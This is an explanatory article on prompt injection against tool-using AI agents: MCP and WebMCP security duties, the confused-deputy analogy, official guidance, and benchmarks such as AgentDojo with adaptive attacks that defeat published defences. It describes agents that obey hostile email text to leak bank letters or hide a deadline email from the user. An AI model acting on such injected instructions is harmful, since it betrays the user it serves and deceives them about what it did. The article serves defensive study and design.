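# Agent design and tool correctness in the safe handling of returned tool data

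## What a tool returns and what makes a tool correct

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary code, called the harness, carries it out. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a request to use a tool, which is a function such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. The harness runs the function and passes the result back to the model. Some tools are part of the agent program. Others come from tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools and run them on request. Many agents find and call these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard.

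Much of what tools return is text that outsiders wrote, such as an email from a stranger, a web page, or a comment that a customer typed into a form. An outsider can put instructions in that text, and the model may follow them. Preventing this sometimes depends on whether the tools work correctly, but an attack can also succeed when they all do. In that case, the protection has to come from the agent's design or from the model.

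### One turn of a mail assistant

A mail assistant might have two tools. `search_emails` takes a query and returns the matching messages from the user's mailbox. `send_email` takes an address, a subject and a text, and sends the message from the user's account. The user types, "Find the plumber's invoice and tell Anna what we owe."

The harness builds a prompt from the builder's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model can respond with a final answer or a tool call. Here it calls `search_emails` with the query "plumber invoice". The harness runs the search, appends the messages it finds to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model then calls `send_email` with Anna's address and the amount. The harness runs that call, appends the confirmation and queries the model once more. The model has no more calls to make,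 so it tells the user that Anna has the amount. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn can involve hundreds of calls.

The model never accesses the mailbox directly. The harness runs every call, so it is a natural place for a check that can refuse one. By the time the model picks an address for `send_email`, the plumber's email is in the same stretch of text as the user's request, called the model's context. "Returned tool data" means everything a tool sends back that may enter this context.

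### Why a model does not keep instructions and data apart

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was told to translate a sentence and instead obeyed an instruction inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a field such as a website's username box, and a poorly written program pastes it into a command that the database runs. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the username separately, so the database never treats the username as code. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

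Goodside's attacker types directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker without this access can leave instructions where the application will fetch them, such as in a web page or an email. They called this indirect prompt injection, showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat, and named assistants that both read and send mail as a target.

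The two slots are hard to build because a language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. This means the model makes no distinction internally between data and instructions, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

To mark where text comes from, model developers wrap it in tags that record its role (system, user, tool), and they train the model to give tool text less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags determine which role several models internally assign to text. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a small classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations, so the classifier could learn only the tags' effects. When they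 then used text whose style conflicted with its tag, the activations matched the style. Text written the way users write registered mostly as user text, even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

The failure does not require an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi et al., 2024) describes a mail client instructed not to act on requests found in emails. When the user asks for a summary, one of the emails is a friendly note about a team event that includes a request for a confirmation, and the model produces the call that sends one.

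Zverev and colleagues measured the problem by planting a trivial question with a one-word answer, once in the instructions and once in the data. They took the cases in which the model answered the question in the instructions, and defined the separation score as the share of those cases in which the answer did not appear when the question was in the data. Nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but lowered the share of questions they answered in the instructions from 67.8% to 50.0%.

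Those scores are out of date, but it is still relevant that none of the models had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build one in. It rotates the numerical vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word enters the model differently as data than as an instruction, and this improves separation scores. However, a higher score does not guarantee separation the way a parameterized query does.

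### Tool correctness, agent design and the model's own resistance

A tool is correct when it meets its specification, returns the requested data faithfully and enforces its own access rules. For example, `search_emails` is correct if it returns the messages that match the query, unaltered, and only from the mailbox of the user who asked. `send_email` is correct if it sends the given text to the given address and does nothing else. The access rules matter because often nothing else enforces them. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, which limits what a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to supply their own guardrails.

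This definition does not cover whether the returned text is safe for a model to read. A stricter specification that also required `search_emails` to remove anything that looks like an instruction would often conflict with the requirement to return messages faithfully. Ordinary mail is full of instructions ("please pay by Friday"), and the user usually wants to know about them. A user who asks to see the suspicious message that arrived this morning wants it word for word.

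Agent design is the architecture, permissions and instructions that the agent's builder chooses. For the mail assistant, this includes whether the model that reads the mail also chooses the recipients, whether `send_email` can reach any address or only the user's contacts, whether the user has to confirm each message, and what standing instructions the model has about emails.

A third factor, separate from both agent design and tool correctness, is the model's trained resistance, which is its learned tendency to ignore instructions in returned data. A builder who rents a model from a laboratory can choose a different one but cannot retrain it. Shaw (2026) makes the same distinctions for the agent experiments in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. The defender controls the code around the model but not its weights, and Shaw assumes that the tools are correct.

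Resistance should be counted separately because it varies widely between models even when everything else stays the same. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 shared scenarios. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that gap may reflect uneven effort, because attackers could switch freely between scenarios and between models, which had anonymous labels.

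### The hostile email, the malicious tool and the faulty tool

A stranger sends the user an email that includes an instruction for the assistant to forward the user's bank letters to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, `search_emails` returns the stranger's message word for word along with the rest. The model follows the instruction and calls `send_email`.

Both tools are correct here. The search tool returned matching messages, unaltered, from the right mailbox, and the other tool sent the text it was given to the address it was given. Hostile third-party text that arrives through a working tool is called contaminated output, and debugging the tool cannot remove it. If anything, a better search tool delivers the hostile message more reliably. Because correctness offers no protection in this case, any protection must come from agent design or trained resistance.

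In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues used, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack they show, the summary looks ordinary to the user.

*The malicious tool.* If `search_emails` comes from a tool server whose author is a thief, it can return a message that nobody sent. If that message carries instructions, the model receives the same text as in the hostile email, and any defence that works on the text alone works equally well here. A false result with no instructions in it is harder to handle. For example, the tool could return the plumber's real invoice with only the account number changed, and the assistant would pass that number on to Anna, as the user wanted. The model would have no instructions to resist, and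 a rule about recipients would not help. The agent cannot prevent a `send_email` tool from secretly copying every message to the tool's author either, because in both examples the only thing missing is a correct tool.

A malicious tool can also attack before the model calls it. The model needs a description of each tool to choose among them, so the harness puts those descriptions into the prompt. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts hostile instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) explains this attack, which the security firm Invariant Labs had described, and a variant in which the server swaps in a hostile description after the user has approved a harmless one. Invariant Labs had demonstrated the variant with a malicious server connected alongside a WhatsApp server. Willison adds that the WhatsApp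 server could be vulnerable even without the malicious one, since anyone can send its owner a hostile message, as with the hostile email.

A model that resists contaminated tool output does not necessarily resist tool poisoning. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with byte-identical attack text placed in the data a tool returned and, separately, in the tool's description. With Gemini-3-Flash, the attack succeeded 8.8% of the time through the returned data and 74.6% through the description. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, with rates of 54.9% and 6.8%. Moving the text reversed the ranking in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models. But for the median model, testing only returned data understated the higher of its two attack success rates by only 1.4 percentage points.

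A tool can be faulty because its well-meaning author made a mistake. For example, `search_emails` might fail to check whose mailbox it is searching and return a colleague's payslip, which the assistant then summarizes in good faith for someone with no right to see it. Or `send_email` might paste the subject line into an operating-system command without escaping it, so that a subject containing certain characters runs a program. Willison cites a mistake of this second kind, from a list by Elena Cross, as an implementation error that is easy to fix. The model has done nothing wrong, and the payslip example doesn't even involve an attack. The fault is in the tool, even if a builder can limit the damage, for instance by giving the tool a credential that opens only one mailbox.

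### The confused deputy

The hostile email resembles an older problem in operating systems. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

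Hardy concluded that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for their own ends. Hardy also asked when the code became wrong. The lines that wrote the debugging output were correct when first written and became wrong when the operators added the permission.

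The mail assistant fits the story closely. The stranger can put text in the user's mailbox but cannot send mail in the user's name. The assistant reads that text and can send mail. If the assistant has only `search_emails`, the hostile message can still distort a summary, but it cannot make the assistant send anything. If it also has `send_email`, itself a correct tool, it can leak the bank letters by mail, even though the code of `search_emails` has not changed.

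The comparison is weaker when it comes to the remedy. Hardy wanted the user to give the compiler a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that debugging output would be written on the user's authority alone. That works because the compiler's programmer can keep the two files apart in the code. A language model, however, mixes the user's request and the stranger's text before it produces anything. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk designers can reduce but not remove. He recommends using safeguards in ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and lowering the model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more right to send the user's mail than the stranger has.

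### Attack success rate and utility

Experiments on these defences report attack success rate and utility, usually as defined in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment in which the tools work properly but some of the data they return is hostile. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. *AgentDojo* measures utility both with and without attacks, and counts a task completed during an attack only if the attack had no side effects.

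Suppose a tester gives the mail assistant 20 user tasks and pairs each with 5 attacker goals, all of which involve sending an email, for a total of 100 attack cases. With no attack present, the assistant completes 18 of the 20 tasks, so its utility is 90%. Under attack, it carries out the attacker's goal in 30 cases, an attack success rate of 30%. In another 60, it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, and in the remaining 10 it does neither.

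When the builder removes `send_email`, the attack success rate drops to zero. But the assistant can no longer do the 8 of 20 tasks that require sending something. It completes 11 of the other 12, so utility without attacks falls from 90% to 55%. Reporting only the attack success rate would hide this loss.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. An email sent to the attacker's address shows that the attack succeeded, but an email alone doesn't, since the user may have asked for one. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs under both rules and found a success rate of 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted, and 1.2% when the details of the call also had to match.

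Attack success rates also depend on the denominator. Debenedetti and colleagues divide by cases, each a fixed pairing of task and attacker goal. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, with no limit on how often an attacker could retry, and report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or about 3%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so an agent that fails in 5% of attempts may be much less secure than one that fails in 5% of cases.

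## What standards and official guidance ask of tools and of agents

The main written rules for handling returned tool data come from the maintainers of MCP, Google's Chrome team, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Their documents set out who is responsible for what, but they don't report tests of whether the measures stop attacks. Builders also don't always follow the rules. For example, the MCP specification requires servers to control access, but the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that many implementations have no authentication.

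### What MCP requires of servers and clients

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is dated 28 July 2026. Its *Tools* page ends with one list of duties for servers and another for clients. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often tools run and sanitize tool outputs. Clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before passing them to the model, set timeouts and keep logs. The client is the part of the agent program that connects to tool servers, so its duties fall on whoever builds the agent. A later draft on the official MCP site has the same two lists.

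In internet standards, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks one that an implementer may set aside for a good reason. A server that returns unsanitized output therefore violates the specification, while a client that passes the output straight to the model may still comply.

The stricter wording applies to the server, which has less information about the danger than the client does. The server behind `search_emails` has access to a query and a mailbox, but not to what the user asked the assistant to do or whether the assistant can also send mail. The client has both pieces of information. However, the server may have information the client lacks about where each piece of text came from.

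### What "sanitize" can mean for ordinary language

The specification doesn't define "sanitize". On the web, the word often refers to escaping. Suppose a customer types a comment that contains a script, hoping it will run in other visitors' browsers. Before inserting the comment into a page, a well-written site replaces every `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as `<` but never treats as the start of a tag. The script doesn't run, and visitors see the comment exactly as typed. This works on any script because only a few characters can make a browser interpret text as code.

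English has no such characters to escape. "Please forward the bank letters to this address" could be the user's own request, a colleague's request or an attack, depending on who wrote it and for whom. A server can't neutralize the sentence by replacing characters, and if it deletes the sentence, it no longer returns the message faithfully. Encoding the text doesn't help as escaping does, because the model has to decode the text to use it and then reads the instruction.

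A server can still remove content with a definite form, such as scripts, invisible characters, passwords and other users' records. This is worth doing, but a hostile email written in plain sentences would pass through unchanged. The NSA also recommends scanning outputs for disallowed keywords and for signs of indirect prompt injection. An attacker can avoid a keyword list by rewording the email, and the list might flag a harmless newsletter about prompt injection.

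The vagueness also makes it hard to check whether a server complies. Model Context Protocol's index of proposals lists as final a rule that new additions to the standard need conformance tests. Anyone writing a test for "sanitize tool outputs" would first have to decide which sentences a correct server removes.

### Output schemas

Part of the clients' duty to validate results is easier to define when a tool declares an output schema, a formal description of the shape of its results. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns numbers for the temperature and humidity and a string for the conditions. If a tool has a schema, the server's structured results MUST match it, and clients SHOULD check that they do.

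The temperature field accepts only numbers, so an attacker cannot put a sentence in it. The conditions field accepts any string, so "Partly cloudy" and a paragraph of instructions are equally valid. The tool's author could prevent this by listing the permitted values, such as "sunny" and "rain". But `search_emails` has to return subjects and bodies that strangers wrote, and no list of permitted values can cover those.

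Some text can also reach the model without passing the check. For compatibility with older clients, the specification recommends that servers return structured data a second time as text. In one of its examples, the structured result is a list of two users, and the text is a sentence giving their names and addresses. A client that validates the list but passes the sentence to the model has not validated what the model reads. Error messages can also reach the model unchecked, since clients SHOULD pass a failed tool's message to the model so that it can correct the call.

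### State handles

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the July version removed sessions, which had let a server connect one call to the next. A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns a handle, a string that the model includes in later calls. For example, a mail server might return `draft_7` when the assistant creates a draft, and a `send_draft` tool would take `draft_7` as its argument.

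Handles pass through the model's context, so a hostile email could get the model to reveal one or to use a different one. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) warns that an attacker who plants or reads a handle in this way has a valid credential, but that is true only if the server treats knowing the handle as permission to use it. For servers that authenticate their callers, the specification advises that "a handle is a name, not a capability". Unlike a capability, as in Hardy's remedy, a name does not carry the right to use the draft, so the server should check on every call whether the caller has that right, as Kale also recommends.

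With the check in place, a stranger who learns `draft_7` and calls the server from another account gets nothing. Servers without authentication can't make the check, so the specification recommends that their handles be hard to guess and expire. All of this is non-binding advice to tool builders.

The check doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If the hostile email causes the assistant to send `draft_7`, the request arrives with the user's own credentials, and a correct server accepts it.

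### Tool annotations

Apart from a display title, a server can give each tool four annotations that describe its behaviour. If the server leaves out one of these four, the client assumes the more dangerous value.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning if true |
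| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

The names include "hint" because servers write their own annotations. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, recounts the debate. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

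A client can safely ignore an untrusted server's annotations because every default assumes the worst case. Falling back on the defaults can only make the client more cautious, though users have to confirm more actions. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Annotations set in good faith can also fail to flag contaminated output, because `openWorldHint` describes where a tool reaches and the client needs information about who wrote the text. `search_emails` looks only in the user's own mailbox, so its author could reasonably set the hint to false. A client that inspects only open-world output would then pass the hostile email to the model unchecked.

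### Risk that depends on the whole session

The March post argues that a tool's annotations cannot show how risky the tool is, because the risk depends on what else is in the session. Its example, `search_emails`, is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. An attacker can steal data when the agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Each of the three can come from a different server that is working correctly. The post mentions a demonstration that combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer.

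No single tool's author could be expected to prevent this, since users often combine tools from servers whose authors don't know about each other. Only the client has access to the whole set, and it could use annotations to apply a rule such as blocking open-world tools once the session has accessed private data. However, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

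Such rules would work better with information about each result. Existing annotations describe a tool in advance, so they can't distinguish a search that returns only Anna's emails from one that returns a stranger's. SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal from developers at GitHub and OpenAI, addresses this with trust and sensitivity annotations. According to *MCP tool annotations* (2026), it would label individual responses, and a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall. A trust label, which records whether an attacker could have written the data, would let the client become stricter once the stranger's email has arrived. It would also make safety depend more on tool correctness, because a server that labels the stranger's email as trusted would switch off the client's precautions.

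MCP has not adopted the proposal, SEP-1913. It was a draft in March 2026 and was still a draft in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group led by the proposal's two authors. The group can only make recommendations, and its charter leaves open whether tool responses should have annotations for this purpose at all. The July specification's summary of changes lists no new annotations, and SEP-1913 is not in the index of accepted and final proposals, whose latest entry dates from October 2026. A tool result can already carry annotations for its intended audience, its priority and when it was last modified, but there is no standard annotation for whether an attacker could have written it.

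### Chrome's guides for tool builders and agent builders

WebMCP, a related technology, does have a label for untrusted content. It lets a website offer tools to agents that run in the browser, often while the user is logged in. Google's Chrome team published two security guides for it on 9 June 2026. The first, which the team updated in September, is for websites that build tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The second is for agent builders and covers both tool poisoning, which it calls malicious manifests, and contaminated outputs (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

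| Concern | Advice to tool builders | Advice to agent builders |
|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Set `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return it | Mark the text as data for the model, and scan it with a classifier |
| Long results | Keep each output under about 1,500 characters | Reject any response over a token limit |
| Actions with serious effects | Set `consequentialHint`, for example on payments | Ask the user to confirm, and assume that tools change things unless their description or annotations state otherwise |
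| Other websites | Use `exposedTo` to list the sites that may use the tool | Limit the agent to sites relevant to the task |
| A call the user didn't want | No matching advice | Have a second model, called a critic, compare the planned call with the user's request |

Most of the advice to tool builders is about giving the agent information. `untrustedContentHint` changes nothing unless the agent reacts to it. `exposedTo` enforces limits on which other websites can use a tool, but it has no effect on a hostile comment that the tool returns. Length limits give an attacker less space, but a harmful instruction can fit in one sentence.

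The agent builders' guide divides its measures into deterministic ones, which always behave the same way, and probabilistic ones, which depend on a model. Limiting the agent to certain sites is deterministic, because ordinary code can refuse every other address. The guide's deterministic group also includes a system instruction that tells the model to recognize `untrustedContentHint`, but that measure is probabilistic because the model may fail to follow the instruction. Spotlighting, the practice of marking untrusted text as data, is also probabilistic, and the guide classes it correctly.

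A critic typically receives the user's request, the tool's name and the call's arguments, but not the untrusted content, so hostile text can't reach it directly. If the user asked for a summary of the week's mail, a call to `send_email` with the bank letters is clearly out of place. But if the user asked the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice, the critic can't check the account number without the invoice.

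### Guidance from the NSA and the NCSC

The NSA's May 2026 guidance is for developers and for organizations that adopt MCP. Its main rule for returned data is not to implicitly trust a tool's output, even when the tool has passed an earlier review. The rule applies to the hostile email because a review of `search_emails` would find nothing wrong with the tool.

The NSA recommends filtering and logging each tool's output before it reaches the next component. It adds that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and offer only partial protection. Much of its other advice limits the damage when a filter misses something. It advises organizations to run each tool in a sandbox, deny it any access it doesn't need, keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, and route outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only specified destinations. This last measure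 would stop a hijacked mail assistant from uploading the bank letters to an unknown website, but not necessarily from emailing them to the attacker, because email goes out through the organization's own mail service, which the proxy has to permit. Blocking that route requires a rule about recipients, which is part of agent design.

The NSA concludes that MCP's security depends heavily on how carefully people implement it, because the protocol guarantees little. It quotes MCP's documentation, which states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

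The NCSC's guidance is the post by David C, who does not expect a complete fix for prompt injection. He recommends restricting the model's privileges, marking untrusted content and monitoring the system, according to the summary in *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025). If he is right, no server can fully satisfy MCP's requirement to sanitize outputs, at least if "sanitize" means making text harmless to a model.

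### Whether the guidance puts the burden on tool builders

One objection to Chrome's guidance is that it makes websites responsible for the behaviour of agents they don't control. *WebMCP hands publishers the liability. Nobody’s saying so*, a post by a marketing consultant, argues that agent builders control the model and its safety measures and earn money from users, while the website earns nothing directly from an agent's visit. If a customer review hijacks an agent, the incident still leads back to the website's domain. The post predicts that moderating reviews will become a security task and websites will need an inventory of their tools and logs of what each one returned. Kale similarly complains that the July version of MCP moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the computers where agents run.

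The post's main evidence is weak. It relies on Chrome's advice to expose tools only to trusted origins, but that advice covers which other websites may use a tool, and the tool's builder sets that list. Neither guide assigns legal liability. The agent builders' guide also addresses much of the post's complaint, although Chrome did not write it as a reply. It gives agent builders the longer list of duties and warns them that even trustworthy sites can return hostile text. The consultant concedes that WebMCP is at an early stage and that reputational damage will push agent builders to take on some of the burden.

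In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides, Huang (2025) lists as unresolved which responsibilities belong to WebMCP and which to agents. In one example, a shop names a tool `finalizeCart`. The user only wants to see the cart, but the agent could take the name to mean that the tool completes the purchase. The shop could blame the agent for misunderstanding, and the agent's builder could blame the shop for an ambiguous name. Huang notes that this is not really a security problem.

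Dividing the work of handling contaminated output is practical because a website's developers know which fields customers can write in and can easily set `untrustedContentHint`, while only the agent's builder can decide what the agent does with that information. How much the agent depends on the website is determined by how it treats output without the hint, and Chrome's guide is inconsistent about this. It recommends spotlighting for output that has the hint, which leaves the agent less protected whenever a website omits it. But the guide's sample system instruction classifies all WebMCP output as untrusted, so a missing hint would make no difference. MCP's default for `openWorldHint` is closer to the sample instruction, since the client treats a tool as dealing with the outside world unless a trusted server sets the hint to false.

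## How defences are tested and how a test can mislead

The official guidance recommends spotlighting, critics and filters without measuring how well they work. Researchers measure this by putting an agent in a simulated environment that contains attacks and counting how often they succeed. The result depends on the tasks, the attack text and the scoring as well as the defence. Spotlighting, for example, let through as few as 1% of attacks in one test and more than 95% in another.

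### The standard experiment

The most popular test environment is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank, a travel agency, a Slack workspace, and an office workspace with mail, calendar and files. Each of these has a state, such as the contents of an inbox, and tools that read or change that state. AgentDojo's 74 tools are ordinary Python functions.

A test case combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to send a security code from the user's mail to an outside address. The test harness first writes the attack text somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. The agent then receives the user's request, chooses tools and reads what they return. When it stops, one function checks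 whether it completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

Both functions are ordinary code that inspects the environment's state. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 cases: 40 × 6 in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that AgentDojo can also run each attacker goal on its own, as if the user had asked for it. Without this control, a low attack success rate might only mean that the agent can't carry out the attack. One travel goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information.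 It succeeded in 0% of cases, and GPT-4o often did only one of the two.

Because AgentDojo's tools all work correctly, any difference between two results comes from the model or the agent's design. A good result therefore provides no evidence about how an agent would handle a mail tool that mistakenly returns a colleague's payslip. Testing that requires a benchmark with faulty or hostile tools.

The mix of tasks in a test also affects how well a defence scores. One defence in AgentDojo, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and withholds the rest. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker's goal requires changing or sending something. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. That share would probably be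 higher for a mail assistant whose users mostly ask it to send replies, so the filter would protect them less.

### Benchmarks with different tasks

In AgentDojo, an agent can usually plan every step from the request alone. For example, to pay a bill stored in a named file, it reads the file and sends the money. Only 6 of the 97 user tasks need replanning. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) also cites this count. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little utility in AgentDojo, but it could fail often in practice.

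*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks that all need replanning. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction in returned data can do well in AgentDojo, but in AgentDyn it prevents the agent from finishing.

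The benchmark pairs these tasks with attacker goals to make 560 cases. Almost all of the ten defences that Li and colleagues tested either let through too many attacks or blocked too much legitimate work. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced utility to near zero because they could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. The default attack was the same generic text that AgentDojo uses, so the defences are probably less secure than the results suggest.

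CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a program before the model reads any outside data, combined near-zero attack success with high utility in AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL's attack success rate and utility on AgentDyn were both zero for every model. The zero attack success rate is not evidence of security, because an agent that completes no tasks is also unlikely to complete an attack. Both results may partly reflect missing preparation, since CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. *AutoDojo* omits CaMeL from its own AgentDyn tests for that reason.

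*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help run computer networks. In each of 130 scenarios, the agent reads a ticket, log or chat message and chooses one tool. Eighty scenarios contain attacks, and half of those are plausible fakes, such as a note claiming that a manager has approved a change. Ten others contain a change that has really been approved, so a defence that blocks every change will fail them.

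Three small open models without a defence chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack runs. Blocking the configuration tool reduced this to 5% but prevented every approved change. A policy gate, which is ordinary code that looks up the approval in a separate record, allowed no unsafe actions in the 240 runs and permitted every approved change.

The gate's zero result follows almost directly from the set-up, because the attackers could write in tickets but not in the approval record, and none of their changes had a valid approval. Shayoni and colleagues state that they assume the record is accurate, and the experiment confirms that the rule works under that assumption. If the system that stores approvals returned a forged one, the gate would accept it. This agent's safety therefore depends on the approval record being correct, though the text in tickets and logs can be hostile.

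### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses text that the tester chose before knowing the defence. AgentDojo's default attack is static. It addresses the model and the user by name and claims that the attacker's task has to come first. With both names correct, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, but naming the wrong model reduced this to about 23%.

Suppose the builder of a mail assistant adds a filter that removes any message addressed to an AI model. The filter stops AgentDojo's default attack every time, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. An attacker who learns about the filter can get past it by rewriting the message as a note from a plumber, saying that an invoice is valid only once a certain letter has been forwarded. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker has revised to beat a particular defence.

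Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Even choosing the best of four fixed attack texts for each case raised the attack success rate by about 10 percentage points. But many researchers later tested their defences mainly with existing attack texts.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

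Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the 12, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are for jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get harmful output. The other ten are for prompt injection:

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after each tool result |
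| Training | StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate detector to flag hostile text |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate |

All the attacks repeatedly propose texts, score the results, and revise the most promising ones. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to find which changes of wording make the desired output more likely. They need access to the model's weights and are still unreliable on text. Nasr and colleagues used them only against RPO. In reinforcement learning, a second model learns to write better attacks by receiving a reward when one works. Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, using the target's responses and a score from another model. For the human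 attacks, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. AgentDojo's static attack had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, while the search attack reached 96%. The next table gives results for defences that a builder can add to an existing model. The attack success rates come from 80 selected AgentDojo cases, and the utility figures come from all 97 user tasks.

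| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
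| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

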